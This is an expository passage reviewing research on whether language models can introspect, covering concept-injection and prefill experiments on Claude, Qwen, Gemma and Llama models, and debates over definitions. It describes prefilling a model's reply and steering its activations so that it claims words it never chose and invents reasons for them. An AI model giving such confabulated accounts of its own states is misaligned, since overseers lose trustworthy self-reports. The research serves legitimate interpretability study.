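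An image from earlier in the same chat is a borderline case. If the user who asked for the picnic snapshot asks two messages later, "did you mean to put 1974 on the border?", the model can answer yes by reading her request, and so could anyone else who can see the chat. The answer is therefore a claim about the record, even though it is worded as a claim about intention. It would be introspective only if it depended on the model's internal state when it produced the picture.

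Some of that state may still be available. To write each new token, a model uses vectors it computed for the earlier tokens in the conversation. Software either stores these vectors or has the model recompute them from the same text, so a later answer can depend on them. But if a separate generator drew the snapshot, the language model's vectors can't reflect how the generator chose the faces.

### The prefill experiment

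In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested claims like "I meant to say that" in nine Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic announced the results in October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*, so none of the models is recent.

In the experiment, the user gives the model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asks for the word that comes to mind. Lindsey writes the model's reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". The user then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models usually answer correctly that it was an accident.

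To find out what this answer depends on, Lindsey changed the model's internal state without changing the text. A model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector. The numbers in these vectors are called activations. Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread", recorded the activations just before its reply, and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. The resulting vector roughly represents the concept of bread.

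He then added this vector to the activations for the sentence, which comes before the prefilled word, and asked the question again. In the "bread" example, Claude Opus 4.1 now answered that it had meant to say the word. It also made up a reason why bread had come to mind, then backed away from it.

Lindsey repeated the experiment with 50 random sentence-word pairs, and another model judged whether each answer disowned the word. The paper plots the rates for Claude Opus 4.1 without giving percentages, but reports that the model disowned the word significantly less often when Lindsey added the matching vector in a range of layers around the middle of the network. The effect was largest just past the halfway point.

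Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest reductions, though many of the other models also showed some effect. Small differences between models mean little because, with 50 trials, a rate near one half has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Lindsey also took each model's best result across many layers and five strengths, which would make chance variation look like a small effect.

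The controls are the strongest part of the experiment. In one, Lindsey added the vector for a different random word to test whether any disturbance would make the model accept the prefill. In another, Lindsey added the matching vector only after the prefill, to the tokens of the question about whether the word was an accident, and this did not produce a similar effect. So for the model to claim the word, bread has to be represented in its activations before the word appears, and not only while the model answers.

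Lindsey concludes that the model checks its output against an earlier intention, meaning its stored prediction of what it was about to say. A simpler possibility is that it rereads the sentence and judges whether "bread" would be a natural response. The experiment doesn't fully distinguish between these explanations, because the added vector alters the model's representation of the sentence, and a fresh judgement would use that representation too. Lindsey checked whether the model could still repeat the sentence word for word, to make sure the vector had not overwritten it. He also accepts that the model could be using something between the raw text and a finished intention.

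On either explanation, the answer depends on internal activations that a reader of the chat cannot see. The check can also fail, as it did when the model claimed a word that Lindsey had written. It could probably fail without tampering with activations, too. If the sentence were about a bakery and someone prefilled "bread", the model would be unlikely to disown the word, because it was likely to write it anyway.

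In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues tested prefills without altering any activations. They found that Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35 per cent of the prefills that went against its preferences, with no false positives.

### Noticing an added concept

In another of Lindsey's experiments, the user tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it (a method known as concept injection) and will do so on half of the trials, then asks whether it detects one. In the prefill experiment, the model is not told that anyone might alter its activations.

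A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because a strong enough bread vector makes a model say "bread" whatever the question. A model that had already said the word could infer from its own text that something was wrong, just as a reader could.

With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. None of the released models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Adding the vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network, and adding vectors there had no effect in the prefill experiment. The two abilities therefore probably depend on different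 mechanisms.

Some failed replies contradicted themselves. After Lindsey injected the vector for "ocean", the model once answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When he made the injection too strong, the concept dominated the reply. With "dust", for example, the model reported a faint speck of dust, as if it could see one.

The explanation in the prompt also made a large difference. When Lindsey left it out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested awareness of the concept. An ordinary user would ask a question more like this one, without explaining what might have happened inside the model.

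### Follow-ups on open models

Outsiders can't alter Claude's activations, but they can alter those of open models. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They added a concept vector only while the model processed the first exchange of a chat, and removed it before asking whether anyone had injected a concept. They had written the first exchange in advance, so the injection couldn't change its wording and could affect the answer only through the vectors stored for the earlier tokens.

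When the prompt had no further explanation, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. The researchers then added a document containing the abstract of Lindsey's paper and an explanation of how a model could access its earlier states. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9 per cent with an injection and to 0.8 per cent without one, where "yes" is a false positive. These figures are average probabilities for the next word, not the share of written answers that were "yes".

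The information seems to have been in the model even when it didn't appear in the answer. When the researchers translated the activations of intermediate layers into words, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100 per cent around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few layers.

Telling a model that it can introspect does not reliably make it introspect well. When the researchers asked a vaguer question, about whether some concept seemed particularly salient, the model was more accurate with meaningless filler text than with a document about introspection of the same length. Its accuracy with the filler was 84 per cent, where guessing would score 50. In a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, the document reduced accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent.

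General uncertainty may also explain some of the effect. Injection changed the probability of "yes" by up to 26 percentage points on confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, compared with up to 39 points on the questions about injection. But uncertainty alone would not enable the model to identify which concept the researchers had added. Under the best prompt, its activations near the end of the network indicated the correct concept, from a list of nine, almost every time for "programming" and 89 per cent of the time for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread".

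*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, looks for the parts of the network that produce the reports, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The researchers found one group of features (recurring patterns in the activations) that promotes the answer "no" by default. A second group, in earlier layers, responds to injected vectors and suppresses the first. Naming the concept depends largely on other mechanisms in later layers, which helps explain why a model can detect an injection but name the wrong concept.

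They also found that the ability comes from later training. The base version of Gemma reported an injected thought about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was one. Another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, began to distinguish between the two cases after a stage of training that compares better and worse answers to the same request. Training on good examples alone did not produce this ability.

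Training may also teach models to deny having internal states. When the researchers removed a direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and its false-positive rate rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. A chatbot's statement that it has no access to its earlier states may therefore be partly a trained habit, and is weak evidence about whether it has such access.

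### What counts as introspection

Researchers disagree about whether to call any of this introspection. Comsa and Shanahan propose a fairly permissive definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). As Lindsey quotes them, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state through a causal process linking the state to the report. A chatbot that rereads its own message and reports that it was trying to draw a 1974 picnic might qualify, since the earlier state produced the message and the message produced the report.

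Song, Lederman and colleagues object to this definition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), because a user could learn just as much from the same message. They count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. Lindsey finds their definition more compelling, and his own criteria also exclude anything the model infers by reading what it has already written. The answer about the border of the picnic snapshot fails both stricter tests, which supports treating it as a claim about the record.

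In an earlier study, *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict what they would do in hypothetical situations. The models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained to predict that same behaviour. Binder and colleagues took this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that outsiders don't have.

Song, Hu and Mahowald offer another explanation in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). According to Lindsey's summary, they found that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and have no advantage in predicting themselves beyond this similarity. They also compared models' statements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that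 a model's statements did not track its own probabilities any better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

Lindsey prefers to call Binder's result self-modelling, because it concerns what a model would do, not its current state. The distinction is reasonable, but self-modelling could still help users. If a chatbot correctly predicted "if you asked me again, I might say 2015", the user would have reason to doubt the date it gave for an image, whether or not the chatbot had introspected.

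Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that privileged access isn't enough for introspection either. A model uses its internal states for everything it does, including deciding whether a film review is positive, which nobody calls introspection. They also want evidence that the model represents its own state as a state. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a vector grew too long could pass an injection test without representing its state that way.

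Singh and colleagues also changed the experiment. In Lindsey's version, every trial is either normal or injected, so a model that detects only that something is unusual will get the right answer. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported an injected thought on these trials too.

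That could have been a fair answer, since the prompt had, in a sense, put a thought in the model, which had no other way to report it. So the researchers added a third option for manipulation through the text. The models still couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart, and neither could Gemma 3 27B. Singh and colleagues could not test Claude. They conclude that success in the original test doesn't establish introspection, not that the models lack it.

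This objection is strong against a literal reading of "I detect an injected thought" but weaker against Lindsey's paper, which itself suggests that a detector of unusual activations could explain the result. The features reported in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also fit that description. The two sides therefore agree on much of what the models do, but disagree about whether such a detector counts as introspection.

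*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is the most recent reply to the sceptics and applies Lindsey's four criteria. A report must be accurate, depend causally on the state it describes, do so through an internal route, and come from a representation of the state itself. The study argues that its experiments support a "functional metacognitive interpretation" because, before answering, the model processes information about its state and regulates whether to express it. Singh and colleagues could accept that injection experiments meet the first three criteria and still dispute that they meet the fourth, which is the hardest to test.

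### Experiments with images

All of these experiments used text, and most of them altered activations in a way that never happens in an ordinary chat. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) also altered activations, but in six vision-language models. They showed each model an image and sometimes added a concept vector while the model wrote its answer. The model had to name the main object it saw, report whether it had an injected thought, and name the thought.

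Only Gemma 3 27B did well. It gave the exact word for the injected concept in 31 per cent of trials with a plain grey image, compared with 3 per cent when the prompt asked for the first word that came to mind. The table shows its results on a more lenient measure that also accepts closely related words. A correct name counted only if the model did not also report seeing the concept.

| Image | Added vector | Reported a thought | Also named it correctly |
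|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | Concept | 44.7% | 34.7% |
| Plain grey | Random | 0% | 0% |
| Generated picture of another object | Concept | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| Photograph of another object | Concept | 12.0% | 1.9% |
| Various | None | 0.3% | Not applicable |

The model's ability to report an injected thought almost disappeared when the image showed more than a grey rectangle, which matters for any application to real pictures. The order of the questions also mattered, and correct reports fell to zero when the prompt asked about the injected thought before asking what the model saw.

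Gemma also confused the two sources. With the grey image, it reported the injected concept as a visible object in 23 per cent of trials, and in 51 per cent when the researchers doubled the injection strength. They then asked for captions of real photographs, without mentioning thoughts. When they added a concept vector taken from pictures to the activations that represent the image, 87 per cent of the captions mentioned an object that wasn't there. In one example, Gemma described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra.

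Gemma also made the opposite error. With a reworded prompt and no injection, it reported an injected thought for 93 per cent of the pictures. The thoughts it reported were associations with what the pictures showed, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also repeated the prefill experiment with pictures. They showed Gemma an object, asked what the main object was, prefilled its answer, and then asked whether it had intended that answer. Gemma accepted the prefilled word 97 per cent of the time when it matched the picture and rejected it 99 per cent of the time when it was unrelated. Even when the researchers injected the unrelated concept beforehand, Gemma accepted at most 1.3 per cent of the unrelated words, whereas the same kind of injection had changed Claude's answers.

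The likely reason is that Gemma compared the word with the picture. Claude had been asked for a free association, which has no right answer, so it had less to compare the word with. Comparing with the picture works well for catching mistakes, but it can't show who wrote the answer. The researchers had supplied both words, yet Gemma accepted the correct one as its own almost every time.

All six models can interpret pictures but not generate them, and the injected concepts were objects and animals, not dates. To run an equivalent test on a chatbot that generates images, researchers could replace its picnic snapshot in the chat history with another generator's version of the same scene, then ask the chatbot whether it had meant to make that picture. If it judged as Gemma did, it would say yes to any picture that matched the request.
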